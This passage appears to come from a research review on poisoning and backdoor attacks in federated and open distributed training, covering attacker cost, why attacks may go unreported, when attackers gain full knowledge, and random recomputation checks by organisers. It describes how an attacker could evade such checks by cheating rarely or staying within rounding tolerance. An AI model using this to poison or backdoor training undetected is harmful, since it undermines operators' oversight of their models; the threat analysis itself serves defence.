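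Apruzzese and colleagues want researchers to describe attackers by cost, including human effort. Of the 88 papers they examined on attacks against machine learning, from leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, only three gave any cost in money. They also see value in defences that work only against attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common. This approach suits a company deciding what to spend on security better than it suits Carlini and colleagues, who want to know whether a defence works at all.

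### Why a lack of reported attacks proves little

Both studies of federated learning rely on arguments about costs and system design rather than records of real attacks, which would be better evidence than cost estimates. An earlier survey by Grosse and colleagues reported some cases of poisoning in industry. Apruzzese and colleagues searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved adversarial examples or gradient calculations. Their search concerned attacks on finished models, so it is not direct evidence about poisoned training.

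Even a thorough search for attacks on distributed learning could easily miss them, because the raw data stay with the workers and secure aggregation can hide the individual updates too. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that an operator whose model reaches 80% accuracy may never learn that it could have reached 85%, because the application has no reliable benchmark. A backdoor is even harder to notice than lost accuracy. An operator that does see strange updates cannot tell from them alone whether they come from an attacker or a broken machine.

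Reports of attacks may be rare because attackers ignore federated learning in favor of crimes that pay better, as the cost estimates suggest, or because successful attacks went unnoticed. Large, sudden damage is less likely to have gone unreported, because users would complain.

### Where full knowledge is close to fact

A few real attackers would know nearly everything. If a company trains a public model further on public data using open-source software, an outsider can assemble most of the system without breaking in. The outsider still wouldn't know the settings, the random choices or any private data the company adds.

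Members of a small federation can learn a great deal about each other's data. If two hospitals average their updates, each can recover the other's exactly, though only after the round has ended. Secure aggregation does not prevent this, because either hospital can subtract its own update from the total. With three hospitals, each can recover only the sum of the other two updates. No hospital sees another's patient records directly, but the updates can reveal something about those records.

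Insiders can know even more, since an employee who runs the server may see the code, the settings and every update that secure aggregation does not hide. According to Shejwalkar and colleagues, an insider who could compromise more than 10% of the phones would probably be able to control the server as well. Such a person could change the model directly and would not need to poison it through the workers.

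Someone who steals data may have knowledge without any such control. Shejwalkar and colleagues describe large data breaches as short-lived events in which the thieves take information but cannot change the systems. If a thief sold the stolen records to a dishonest member of the federation, that member would have extensive knowledge of the data but control only one worker, much like the attacker Zhang and Zhu assume.

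Open training runs, such as those of Prime Intellect, Nous Research and Templar, let strangers join over the internet. By design, they bring an attacker closest to full knowledge, because every contributor needs the training software, the current model and some data. If the organisers also publish the full data set and how they divide it, anyone can work out what an honest worker should send.

Repeating every worker's computation would take as much computing power as all the workers have together. An attacker with that much power might do more harm by entering its machines as workers. In a run with 100 honest machines, a stranger who adds 25 controls a fifth of the total, so a share that seems absurd for Gboard is plausible in a run that strangers can join.

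Public data also help the defender, because an organiser who knows which data a worker should have used can repeat the calculation and compare the results. This is impossible when the data are private medical records. If the organiser rechecks a random tenth of all updates, a worker that cheats in every round has an 88% chance of being caught within 20 rounds, but one that cheats only once has a 90% chance of escaping. The organiser must also accept small differences, because different machines round numbers differently, and an attacker who knows the tolerance can keep its false updates within it.
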